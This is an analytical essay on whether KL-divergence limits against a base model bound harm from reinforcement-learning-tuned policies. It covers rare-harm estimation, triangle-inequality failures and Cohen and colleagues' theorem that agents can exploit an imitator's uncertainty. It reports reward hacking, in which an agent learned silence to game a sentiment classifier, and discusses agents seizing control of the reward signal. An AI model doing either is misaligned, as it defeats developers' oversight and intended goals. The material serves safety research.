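Pinsker's inequality loses most of the KL bound's strength when the harm is rare. At D = 0.1 nats it allows a rise of 22 percentage points, while the exact ceiling for a one-in-a-million harm is 1.2 per cent. From D = 2 onwards it allows any change, while the exact ceiling at D = 2 is still 18 per cent. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same comparison in a statistical setting and finds the exact form much tighter when probabilities are small. It also covers refined versions of Pinsker's inequality.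 One version that suits rare harms is (q−p)² ≤ 2qD for q above p, which implies that q is at most about 2D when p is negligible. At D = 0.006 this gives a ceiling of about 1.2 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent from the ordinary version and 0.1 per cent from the exact bound.

Pinsker's inequality can be applied without knowing p. It limits the total variation distance, so it covers every event, including harms that nobody listed, and limits both increases and decreases in probability. It is also only slightly looser than the exact bound when the event is common. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that a small reasoning model gave unsafe responses to harmful requests 15.4 per cent of the time. With a budget of 0.01 nats, that rate could rise to at most 20.8 per cent by the exact bound and 22.5 per cent by Pinsker's.

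Latif and colleagues apply the inequality to this kind of rate and explain why their own training logs do not support a guarantee. In their GRPO run, they computed the KL penalty with a safety instruction in the prompt but tested the model without one, so the logged divergence describes a different distribution. It is also a per-token average, as is usual with GRPO. The logged value stayed below about 0.0019, which would limit any change to 3 percentage points if it covered a whole response. Responses averaged roughly 750 to 800 tokens, however, so the total would be about 1.4 or 1.5 nats, which would permit a change of more than 80 points.

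### Events that π0 rules out completely

The two-outcome bound guarantees that an event with zero probability under π0 also has zero probability under any policy π with finite KL(π‖π0), however large the budget. This is because ln(q/p) is infinite when p is zero and q is above zero. *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the divergence as infinite whenever the first distribution gives probability to something that the second excludes.

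Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets π move 1 per cent of its probability onto an outcome that π0 would never produce. They prove that, under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, even if π0 copies the trusted policy perfectly. A limit on the opposite divergence, KL(π0‖π), also allows π to produce outcomes that π0 never would.

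This guarantee requires zero probabilities, which language models almost never assign. A model computes a score for each token, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so every token, and therefore every finite text, has a nonzero probability.

Safety training makes harmful text less likely but doesn't eliminate it, so one refusal is very weak evidence that p is zero. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose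 from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

Developers can give some tokens zero probability by truncating the distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and discards the rest. Latif and colleagues sampled with a threshold of 0.95 during training but computed the KL penalty from the untruncated probabilities, so the penalty never treated the discarded tokens as impossible. If they had also truncated π0 in the penalty, the divergence would have become infinite as soon as π could choose a token outside the ones π0 kept, which a policy learning new behaviour will soon do. Giving single tokens zero probability also does little to prevent harms that a model can phrase in many ways. If a developer knows exactly which token or tool to forbid, blocking it directly in π is simpler than relying on a KL argument.

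### Finding out what p is

In practice p is never zero, and someone has to estimate it. An upper limit on p is enough, because the two-outcome divergence of q from p falls as p rises towards q. Overstating p therefore raises the ceiling on q but keeps it valid.

The direct way to bound p is to sample responses from π0 and count the harmful ones. If none of n independent responses is harmful, then p is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a claim that p is below one in a million therefore takes about three million responses, all checked and found harmless, and a claim of one in a billion takes about three billion.

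*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) shows the limits of this method at OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. Their worst forecast concerned a model that used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2 after release, about 21 times as many, mostly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. They also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a still rarer failure, one that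 a million test prompts would probably miss but that would occur about a hundred times in ten billion prompts after release.

Importance sampling can estimate lower probabilities. It draws samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then weights each one by how much less likely it is under the model of interest. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies this method to the choice of inputs. Angell and colleagues apply it to outputs. They add a vector to the model's internal state that makes it less likely to refuse, sample from this unsafe version, and reweight. They could estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, but for a simpler event, in which the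 model's top choice is one particular token.

These are estimates, but a certificate needs an upper limit. If the unsafe version rarely produces some type of harm that π0 does produce, a finite sample can miss that type entirely. The estimate will then be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. Forecasts extrapolated from the most dangerous-looking test cases have a similar weakness. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* notes that they are too low when real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test set.

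The value of p also depends on the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer went from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The first figure is far too small to check against their 10,000 direct samples. With a budget of 1 nat on each prompt, the ceiling on q would rise from 4.6 to 24 per cent. Since a 300-million-fold change in p moves the ceiling only about fivefold, a moderate error in p has little effect on the bound. The bound is much weaker on prompts where p isn't small.

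Testing π directly can take far fewer responses than estimating p. With a budget of 0.1 nats, three million clean responses from π0 show that q is at most 1.2 per cent. About 250 clean responses from π itself, on the same distribution of prompts, support the same limit with the same confidence. Estimating p and applying the KL bound makes more sense if one thorough study of π0 can serve many modified versions, or if π might behave differently when tested. In the second case, the developer would have to enforce the budget in the policy's design, as Cohen and colleagues did in their experiments, because a divergence measured only during tests could mislead in the same way as a harm rate measured only then.

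## What follows if the base model only approximates the policy we trust?

The limits on harm in the previous section depend on p, the probability of harm under the base policy π0. But people usually trust a different policy, τ, which π0 only imitates. Even if π is close to π0 in KL divergence and π0 is close to τ, π may not be close to τ, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality as distances on a map do.

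### Four requirements for a distance

Mathematicians call a measure of distance a metric if it meets four requirements, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, set out for probability distributions:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is zero only between identical distributions.
3. It is symmetric, so the distance from P to Q equals the distance from Q to P.
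4. It obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from P to R is at most the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R.

KL divergence meets only the first two. The customer-service example has already shown that it isn't symmetric.

KL divergence can violate the triangle inequality even when it is symmetric, as it is between Gaussian distributions with equal variance. Between two Gaussians with variance 1 and means a and b, the divergence is (a−b)²/2 in either direction. If three such Gaussians have means 0, 1 and 2, the divergence between each adjacent pair is 0.5 nats, so the triangle inequality would allow at most 1 nat between the outer two. The divergence between them is actually 2 nats, because doubling the distance between the means quadruples the divergence.

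### Two tiny divergences and an infinite one

For other distributions the failure has no limit at all. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, KL(π‖π0) and KL(τ‖π0) can both be at most ε while KL(π‖τ) is infinite. The proof needs only one event, such as an insult. Let τ give it probability zero, and let π0 and π both give it probability x, where x is half of ε or one half, whichever is smaller. Then:

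- KL(π‖π0) is 0, because the two policies are identical.
- KL(τ‖π0) is ln(1/(1−x)). For x up to one half this is at most 2x, and so at most ε.
- KL(π‖τ) contains the term x·ln(x/0), which is infinite.

In this proof, the base policy's divergence from τ is already infinite, without any reinforcement learning or other modification. An infinite divergence means only that π sometimes does something τ never does. The harm may still be rare, since the probability x that π insults people can be tiny.

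Even when all the divergences are finite, a tuned policy can look close to the base model and still be much further from the policy we trust. Suppose a harmful action has probability 10⁻⁹ under the trusted policy τ, 1 per cent under the base model π0 and 10 per cent under the tuned policy π. Then KL(π‖π0) is 0.144 nats and KL(τ‖π0) is 0.010 nats, so both policies look close to the base model. But KL(π‖τ) is 0.10 × ln(10⁸) + 0.90 × ln(0.90), which is 1.842 − 0.095, or about 1.75 nats.

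A developer who used τ's harm probability of one in a billion in the two-outcome bound, with a budget of 0.144 nats, would calculate a ceiling on harm of just under 1 per cent. The modified policy causes harm about ten times as often. The bound itself is sound, and gives a ceiling of exactly 10 per cent when p is π0's own harm probability of 1 per cent.

### What training by prediction controls

In the ideal case, where every training example comes from τ, an imitator's training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln π0(y) over responses y that τ writes. Adding and subtracting ln τ(y) splits it in two:

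E_τ[−ln π0(y)] = E_τ[−ln τ(y)] + KL(τ‖π0).

The first term on the right does not depend on π0, so better prediction lowers only KL(τ‖π0). Cohen and colleagues say that a small value of this divergence is typically all we can expect from an imitator. Developers can't measure the divergence directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle*, a theoretical study of pre-training, that calculating it requires the true probability of each text, which nobody knows. The cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the divergence.

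KL(τ‖π0) is an average over what the trusted policy τ writes, so text that τ never writes affects it only by taking up probability that the base model π0 could have given to text τ does write. If τ essentially never causes a harm and π0 causes it with probability p, this adds −ln(1−p) to the loss, or roughly p nats per response. Cutting p from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats, but cutting it further to one in a billion lowers the loss by only another 0.0001. There is almost no training pressure to make this second reduction, even though the claim that π0 is as safe as τ depends on it.

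Chen and colleagues define a model's coverage profile as the probability that a text drawn from the data is at least N times as likely under the data distribution as under the model. They prove that next-token prediction can shrink this probability faster than it shrinks the KL divergence. A model with a small coverage profile rarely gives far too little probability to what people do, but a safety argument needs a limit on the opposite error, where π0 makes a response far more likely than τ does.

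*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) provides some direct evidence of that opposite error. The paper used one language model as the true distribution, so that every text had a known probability, and compared a second model's estimates with it. The second model underestimated the probability of most sequences from the true distribution, more severely for rarer ones. It also overestimated the probability of most randomly built, ill-formed sequences, which is an error in the unsafe direction. However, the models were small by present standards, and the random sequences were nonsense rather than harmful text.

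Training data also come from many writers, only some of them careful, and a model that imitated the data perfectly would imitate the careless writers too. If τ is the policy of the careful writers and they produce 5 per cent of a corpus, KL(τ‖corpus) is at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, but KL(corpus‖τ) can be infinite.

Good prediction does limit harm a little. If τ never causes the harm and KL(τ‖π0) is at most ε, the two-outcome argument gives p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε). In the example above, ε is 0.010, so p is at most 1 per cent, and a budget of 0.144 nats then keeps q at or below 10 per cent. This argument is valid because it bounds the probability of harm under π0 and does not use KL(π‖τ). But a strong guarantee requires extremely accurate prediction. Showing that p is below one in a million would require ε to be about a millionth of a nat over a whole response. Chen and colleagues found that the divergence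 of trained models grew in proportion to sequence length in a graph-reasoning task. At 0.01 nats a token, a 500-token response has an ε of 5 nats, and the limit on p is 99.3 per cent.

### The term that the penalty leaves out

The gap between KL(π‖π0) and KL(π‖τ) has an exact formula. For any response y,

ln( π(y)/τ(y) ) = ln( π(y)/π0(y) ) + ln( π0(y)/τ(y) ).

Averaging both sides over the responses that π writes gives

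KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖π0) + E_π[ ln( π0(y)/τ(y) ) ].

A KL penalty or cap limits KL(π‖π0). The other term, the average of ln(π0/τ) under π, measures how much more probability π0 gives to π's likely responses than τ does. In the example, ln(π0/τ) is 16.1 for the harmful action and −0.01 for everything else, so its average depends heavily on which policy chooses the actions.

| Policy whose actions set the average | Average of ln(π0/τ) | Meaning |
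|---|---|---|
| τ | −0.010 | Minus KL(τ‖π0), the divergence that prediction reduces |
| π0 | 0.151 | KL(π0‖τ) |
| π | 1.603 | The term missing from the penalty |

Adding the missing term, 1.603 nats, to the 0.144 nats of KL(π‖π0) gives the total of 1.75. Reinforcement learning changes π, so it can raise this term while π0 and τ stay fixed. Cohen and colleagues prove that in novel situations a capable agent can exploit this while keeping KL(π‖π0) small, which the next section discusses.

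Estimating the missing term requires the probability τ assigns to each response, which a team of careful people cannot supply. The exception is distillation, where τ is a model and π0 is a copy that takes less compute to run. But a developer who can compute τ(y) can penalise KL(π‖τ) directly and doesn't need π0 as a reference.

### Repairing the argument with a bound on the ratio

Suppose that π0(y) ≤ M·τ(y) for every response y. Then ln(π0/τ) is never above ln M, and neither is its average under any policy, so

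KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖π0) + ln M.

Using an imperfect imitator then adds a fixed ln M nats to the bound, however hard anyone optimises π. If π0 never more than doubles a probability relative to the trusted policy, the added term is 0.69 nats. In the example, M is ten million and the term is 16.1 nats, so the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful.

Such a bound is hard to get because it has to hold for every possible response, including ones that no test will ever sample. It fails if τ gives zero probability to any response that π0 could produce. Small errors also multiply over a response. If π0 can give each token 1.01 times the probability that τ gives it, then over 1,000 tokens M is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and ln M is almost 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues propose letting the imitator ask for help instead of always choosing an action, which amounts to M = 1.

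Work on differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a published result, offers a less demanding condition. It uses the Rényi divergence of order k, for k above 1:

D_k(π0‖τ) = ln( E_π0[ (π0/τ)^(k−1) ] ) / (k−1).

As k falls to 1 this becomes the KL divergence, and as k grows without limit it becomes the log of the largest ratio, as *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) explains. An inequality in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) links Rényi divergences among any three distributions. Its KL version is

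KL(π‖τ) ≤ k/(k−1) · KL(π‖π0) + D_k(π0‖τ).

In the example, k = 2 gives a limit of 11.8 nats, and k = 1.15 gives 1.75, which is the true value. So a finite Rényi divergence can give a limit without a uniform bound on the ratio. But it must be the divergence from π0 to τ, and training by prediction doesn't control that direction.

### Gaussian policies are better behaved

For Gaussians, the two divergences alone are enough to limit the whole. Zhang and colleagues proved that if KL(P‖Q) is at most ε1 and KL(Q‖R) is at most ε2, both small, then KL(P‖R) is below

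3ε1 + 3ε2 + 2√(ε1ε2),

plus terms that shrink faster than ε1 and ε2. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the exact limit:

KL(P‖R) ≤ ε1 + ε2 + ½·(w1 − 1)·(w2 − 1),

where w1 is the larger solution of w − ln w = 1 + 2ε1, and w2 solves the same equation with ε2. For small divergences this is about ε1 + ε2 + 2√(ε1ε2), the square of √ε1 + √ε2. The square root of KL then behaves almost like a distance. Two steps of 0.01 nats give at most 0.043 nats, and two steps of 1 nat give at most 8.14. The number of dimensions makes no difference.

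In the earlier example, shifting the mean in two steps of half a nat gave a total divergence of 2 nats, but the exact limit is 3.3 nats. Three Gaussians with the same centre reach this limit when, along one axis, P is wider than Q and R is narrower than Q. Samples from P then often fall where R has very little probability.

A safety argument based on this result needs KL(π0‖τ) to be small. For Gaussians, a small divergence in either direction suffices, because Zhang and colleagues show that if one direction is ε, the other is at most about ε + 2ε^1.5, or 0.012 for ε = 0.01. A robot controller that draws its motor commands from a Gaussian could use these results. Xiao and colleagues report that an existing safe reinforcement learning method already uses the older inequality to extend a one-step guarantee to several steps. For two equal steps of ε, Xiao and colleagues' version of the inequality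 lowers the limit from 8ε to 4ε.

The bound for Gaussians does not hold for language models. A Gaussian's mean and variance determine its tails, so changing the tails also changes the middle. But a language model can make one harmful response a million times more likely without changing the relative probabilities of the others. In the running example, KL(π‖π0) is 0.144 nats and KL(π0‖τ) is 0.151 nats. If the distributions were Gaussian, KL(π‖τ) could be at most 0.77 nats, but it is 1.75.

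No formula can give a finite upper bound on KL(π‖τ) from KL(π‖π0) and KL(π0‖τ) alone. Suppose a harm has probability one in a million under π0, 1.2 per cent under π, and e^(−100,000) under τ. Then KL(π‖π0) and KL(π0‖τ) are both about 0.1 nats, while KL(π‖τ) is about 1,200. With rarer harms, KL(π‖τ) can be arbitrarily large while the other two divergences stay at about 0.1.

### Measures that do add up

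Three other measures obey the triangle inequality for all distributions:

- Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability for any event, is half the sum of |π(y) − τ(y)|, and absolute differences obey the triangle inequality.
- Hellinger distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists of square roots √π(y) and √τ(y), divided by √2.
- The maximum log ratio is the largest value of ln(π(y)/τ(y)). It is not symmetric, but it adds up because the largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values.

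| Measure | π to π0 | π0 to τ | π to τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.144 | 0.151 | 1.747 |
| Total variation distance | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.156 | 0.071 | 0.227 |
| Maximum log ratio (nats) | 2.30 | 16.12 | 18.42 |

Part of the original argument still holds for total variation. Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality can turn KL(τ‖π0), the divergence that prediction controls, into a bound on the distance between π0 and τ. With KL(π‖π0) at 0.144 and KL(τ‖π0) at 0.010, π is within 0.27 of π0 and π0 is within 0.07 of τ, so by the triangle inequality π is within 0.34 of τ. This guarantee is valid but loose, since it allows harm 34 per cent of the time when the true rate is 10 per cent. A small maximum log ratio would guarantee much more about rare harms, as a later section explains, but no KL bound implies that the maximum log ratio is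 small.

### Many small stages

Developers often modify a model in stages and measure each stage against the one before, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Each stage can then stay within a small KL limit while the model drifts far from the original.

If each of 100 stages shifts a Gaussian of fixed variance in the same direction, with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per stage, then each shift is about 0.141 standard deviations, since 0.141²/2 is about 0.01. The total shift is 14.1 standard deviations, so the divergence from the starting distribution is 14.1²/2, or about 100 nats, although the per-stage divergences sum to only 1 nat.

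If k equal shifts all go in one direction, they multiply the divergence by k². *Concentrated Differential Privacy* proves that the divergence grows no faster than this if each stage obeys a suitable limit on the Rényi divergences of every order, and notes that Gaussians reach this rate. If the 100 shifts were all at right angles, the total would be 1 nat, and shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. Stages that keep rewarding the same trait, such as agreeing with the user, seem more likely to produce shifts in roughly the same direction.

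With a KL limit alone, rare harms can grow faster than k². Suppose a harm has a probability of one in a million, and each stage uses its full limit of 0.01 nats, measured from the previous stage, to make that harm more likely. The first stage raises the probability to 0.16 per cent, the second to 1 per cent and the third to 2.7 per cent. After twelve stages it passes 50 per cent. The twelve limits add up to 0.12 nats, and a single limit of that size measured from the original model would have kept the harm at or below 1.4 per cent. The actual divergence from that model is about 6.3 nats.

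If each stage caps the maximum log ratio, the bound on the total grows only in proportion to the number of stages. A hundred stages capped at 0.01 nats each give a maximum log ratio of at most 1 nat, so no response can become more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start.

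## Can a capable agent exploit what a predictive base model is unsure about?

The exact formula for KL(π‖τ) contains a term that a KL penalty leaves out, the average of ln(π0/τ) over the modified policy's own responses. Cohen and colleagues ask how far a capable agent can raise that term while staying close to π0. They prove that in an unfamiliar situation some policy earns almost the maximum reward with only a limited, one-time increase in KL from π0, even if τ would never act that way. The proof applies to an idealised base model, and a fine-tuning experiment partly supports the argument for a real one.

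The argument has four premises:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out actions that the people it imitates would never take, because it has no data on what they do there.
2. An agent trained for reward can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
4. A careful imitator should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

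### Why a change of behaviour costs KL only once

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the trusted people act. Each hypothesis h is a policy with a weight w(h), and the weights sum to one. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average

π0(y) = Σ w(h) · h(y).

After each action, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the hypotheses that gave that action a high probability. No term in the sum is negative, so π0(y) is at least w(h)·h(y) for every h. If an agent acts exactly as one hypothesis predicts, its likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/w(h), and so

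KL(h‖π0) ≤ ln(1/w(h)),

however long the agent goes on acting.

Suppose an imitator assigns probability 0.999 to its teacher being a normal one, who is silent at random in 1 per cent of turns, and 0.001 to its teacher being one who never speaks. An agent that never speaks then receives the following KL penalty:

| Silent turn | Probability of silence under π0 | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 4.51 |
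| Second | 10.0% | 2.30 |
| Third | 91.0% | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Permanent silence adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence from π0. Without the second hypothesis, each silent turn would add 4.6 nats, so 20 of them would add 92. The total is lower with the second hypothesis because π0 predicts each turn from the transcript so far, which now includes the agent's own silence.

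### Theorem 1

Cohen and colleagues prove a general result using a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions, and a program of n bits gets weight 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL penalty for acting as the program predicts. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits.

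The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as the agent's next action being likely to send an email to the White House. Suppose E now happens. For any target v below the best expected utility available, there is a policy that beats v and whose KL divergence from π0, over the rest of the agent's life and whatever it observes, is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·P) + d bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

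U is the utility function the agent maximises, P is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far, and d is a constant. The 2024 preprint gives the limit as Δ/log 2. In nats, this is about twice the limit that the proof establishes, so it is true but looser than necessary.

The proof has four steps:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with expected utility above v and then follows it. The program needs U and the product v·P, because it can calculate expected utilities only up to the factor P.
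2. Take any program s in the mixture and build a longer one that runs s until E happens and the search program afterwards. The addition takes at most Δ bits, so the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every s has such a partner. When E happens, the partners together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and from then on they all predict the search program's actions. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 2^Δ.

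The proof does not depend on how the trusted people behave. Even if they acted well a billion times before E, those actions cannot distinguish between hypotheses that differ only after E. The limit also holds for every sequence of actions, not just on average, so capping the maximum log ratio at the same value would not exclude the policy either. By the chain rule, copying π0 adds nothing to the KL divergence, so the agent can wait and keep its whole KL budget until something new happens.

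The theorem is about utility, not harm. To draw a conclusion about harm from it, Cohen and colleagues assume that unsafe strategies, such as seizing control of the reward signal, are the only way to keep reward near its maximum permanently, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. If a safe policy could earn almost as much reward, the theorem would not show whether the agent would choose it or an unsafe one.

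The theorem's practical importance depends heavily on the size of Δ, for which the paper gives no figure. It describes d as small, enough code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. But a budget of 20 nats is only 29 bits, or less than four bytes, which is too little to write a search in any ordinary programming language. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch would use 693 nats. That is far above the budgets in early experiments on short texts, but an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would reach that total allowance after about 69,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents that run for a long time under a per-token limit.

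### Why more training data barely helps

One would expect a base model trained on more human behaviour to support a larger KL budget. But the amount of training data does not appear in Δ directly. Cohen and colleagues say that more data matter only by using up the simple events, which leaves more complex ones to serve as E. (The term K(v·P) can also grow with the history, though for a fixed relative precision it grows at most logarithmically.)

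Proposition 2 states that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "the time is now T", which is always unprecedented when it occurs and has a complexity of about K(T). Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a googol, have very short descriptions.

The proposition guarantees a simple event at some later time, which might fall long after the agent has stopped running. A cruder calculation shows that some unprecedented event is always available immediately, because describing any time T takes at most about log₂T bits plus a small correction. After ten trillion steps, such an event has a complexity of about 54 bits, which adds 37 nats to the KL divergence from switching. A thousand times more history adds only about 7 more nats.

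Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets. They conclude that an imitator meant to restrain a goal-directed agent should not aim for ideal Bayesian prediction.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues used unmodified Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the base policy for an agent that played a teacher in a written conversation. The same unmodified model wrote the student's replies. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of the scores. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more scored replies.

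They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from starting to learn. So they built a cap on the whole episode's divergence into the policy. At each token, the network chooses what fraction of its remaining budget to use, and the software mixes the network's distribution with the base model's until the divergence matches that amount. The software then deducts the log ratio of the chosen token from the budget.

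The study included three agents trained with a KL budget of 20 nats and four trained with 10 nats, but one of the four was discarded because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is defensible in a study of what strong optimisation does, but this leaves three runs at each budget and omits a case in which training failed to find a comparably rewarding policy.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral (0.5). The agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. Most of the KL divergence from both changes came in the first few turns, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did not have enough to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used almost all of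 them to move towards silence, with moderate success.

They then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, whereas it should have fallen if per-token divergence determined how strange the text looked. They advise developers to track the total divergence, not the average per token.

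GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The 95 per cent margins were between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

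### What the experiment supports

The results fit premises 1, 2 and 4. A predictive model gave enough probability to a simple behaviour unlike a teacher's for reinforcement learning to find it, and most of the KL divergence came at the start. Cohen and colleagues say they have not verified premise 3. The theorem's policy is simple because its program is little more than an instruction to search for whatever scores best. Silence is also simple and probably earns the maximum reward in this game, but it would be simple whatever it earned.

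No unprecedented event caused the change, and silence is a poor way to teach but not a catastrophe. In the 2025 conference version, Cohen and colleagues still describe the systems of the time as too weak to show the theorised failure precisely.

They also infer that the agent moved further from real teachers than from the base model. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they argue that a 10-nat budget would allow the behaviour only if, in at least one in 22,000 real conversations, a teacher kept responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". That rate is implausible, as they say, but they did not measure it. The inference also assumes that the agent behaves this way every time. If it did so in half its conversations, the two-outcome formula shows that its divergence from real teachers would have to exceed 10 nats only if the real rate were below one in two billion. The argument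 is therefore stronger for the 20-nat agents, which were consistently silent, although their threshold is a much lower rate of one conversation in e²⁰, or about 485 million.

### Real models are not Solomonoff inductors

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because it requires the output of every possible program. The argument for taking it seriously anyway is that large neural networks also favour simple explanations. Cohen and colleagues cite talks by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who attributes the networks' success on new data to something like a preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the same argument and cites several more recent studies of this bias towards simplicity.

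The theorem requires more than a preference for simplicity, though. Step 2 of the proof requires the mixture to contain, for every hypothesis, a partner that switches to reward-seeking, and step 4 requires π0 to predict what that partner does next. Solomonoff's mixture meets both conditions by construction. Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length, not its running time, so a three-line search that would take longer than the age of the universe still counts as simple. A language model, however, has a fixed amount of computation for each token.

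The one-time KL increase applies only to behaviour that the base model can easily predict once it has begun, such as silence. Suppose instead that an agent plays brilliant chess and the base model, unable to tell good moves from bad, spreads its probability evenly over 30 legal moves. Each move then adds 3.4 nats, and a game of 40 moves adds 136. More generally, a plan that is too clever for the base model to predict adds KL at each clever step.

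For current models, the danger is clearest for crude exploits, such as repetition, silence or flattery, which a base model readily continues. A better base model would predict a wider range of strategies and so offer less protection against them. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealisation as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning. If the argument works there, they think developers should expect trouble as real systems become more careful and open-minded.

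### A base policy that asks for help

Their proposed remedy is to change the base policy and keep the KL limit. It uses an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps a top set. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer picks. The probability of each action is then the lowest that any hypothesis in the set gives it:

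ν(a) = min over h in the top set of h(a).

These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

In the silent-teacher example, any α up to 0.001 puts both hypotheses in the top set. The imitator gives each action the lower of the two hypotheses' probabilities, which is 1 per cent for silence and zero for speech, so it asks for help the remaining 99 per cent of the time. The real teacher almost certainly speaks, which eliminates the hypothesis that she never does, and the imitator can then continue without help. With an ordinary mixture, the agent could have exploited the same uncertainty to stay silent at a small KL penalty. The agent also cannot make the silent hypothesis more probable by staying silent itself, because this imitator learns only from actions that the demonstrator chose.

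The proof that this restores the bound is short. Suppose τ is in the top set at every step. The minimum over a set that includes τ cannot exceed τ's own probability, so ν(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action, and multiplying over steps gives ν(y) ≤ τ(y) for every sequence. The likelihood-ratio bound M between base and trusted policy is therefore 1, the extra term ln M is zero, and

KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖ν) ≤ D.

Anything τ never does also has probability zero under ν, so a policy with finite divergence from ν never does it either.

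Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that τ stays in the top set at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w(τ), where w(τ) is its prior weight. For 99 per cent confidence, α must be at most a hundredth of w(τ). The guarantee requires τ to be exactly one of the hypotheses, which they concede is often unrealistic. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w(τ), for which they can offer no general guidance.

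A cautious agent also has to ask for help. The theorem bounds the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking, but that sum can be finite even if the requests never stop. For example, if the probability falls as t^(−0.4), the sum is finite and the agent still makes about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. The bound is proportional to 1/α³, so it is very large for any realistic α.

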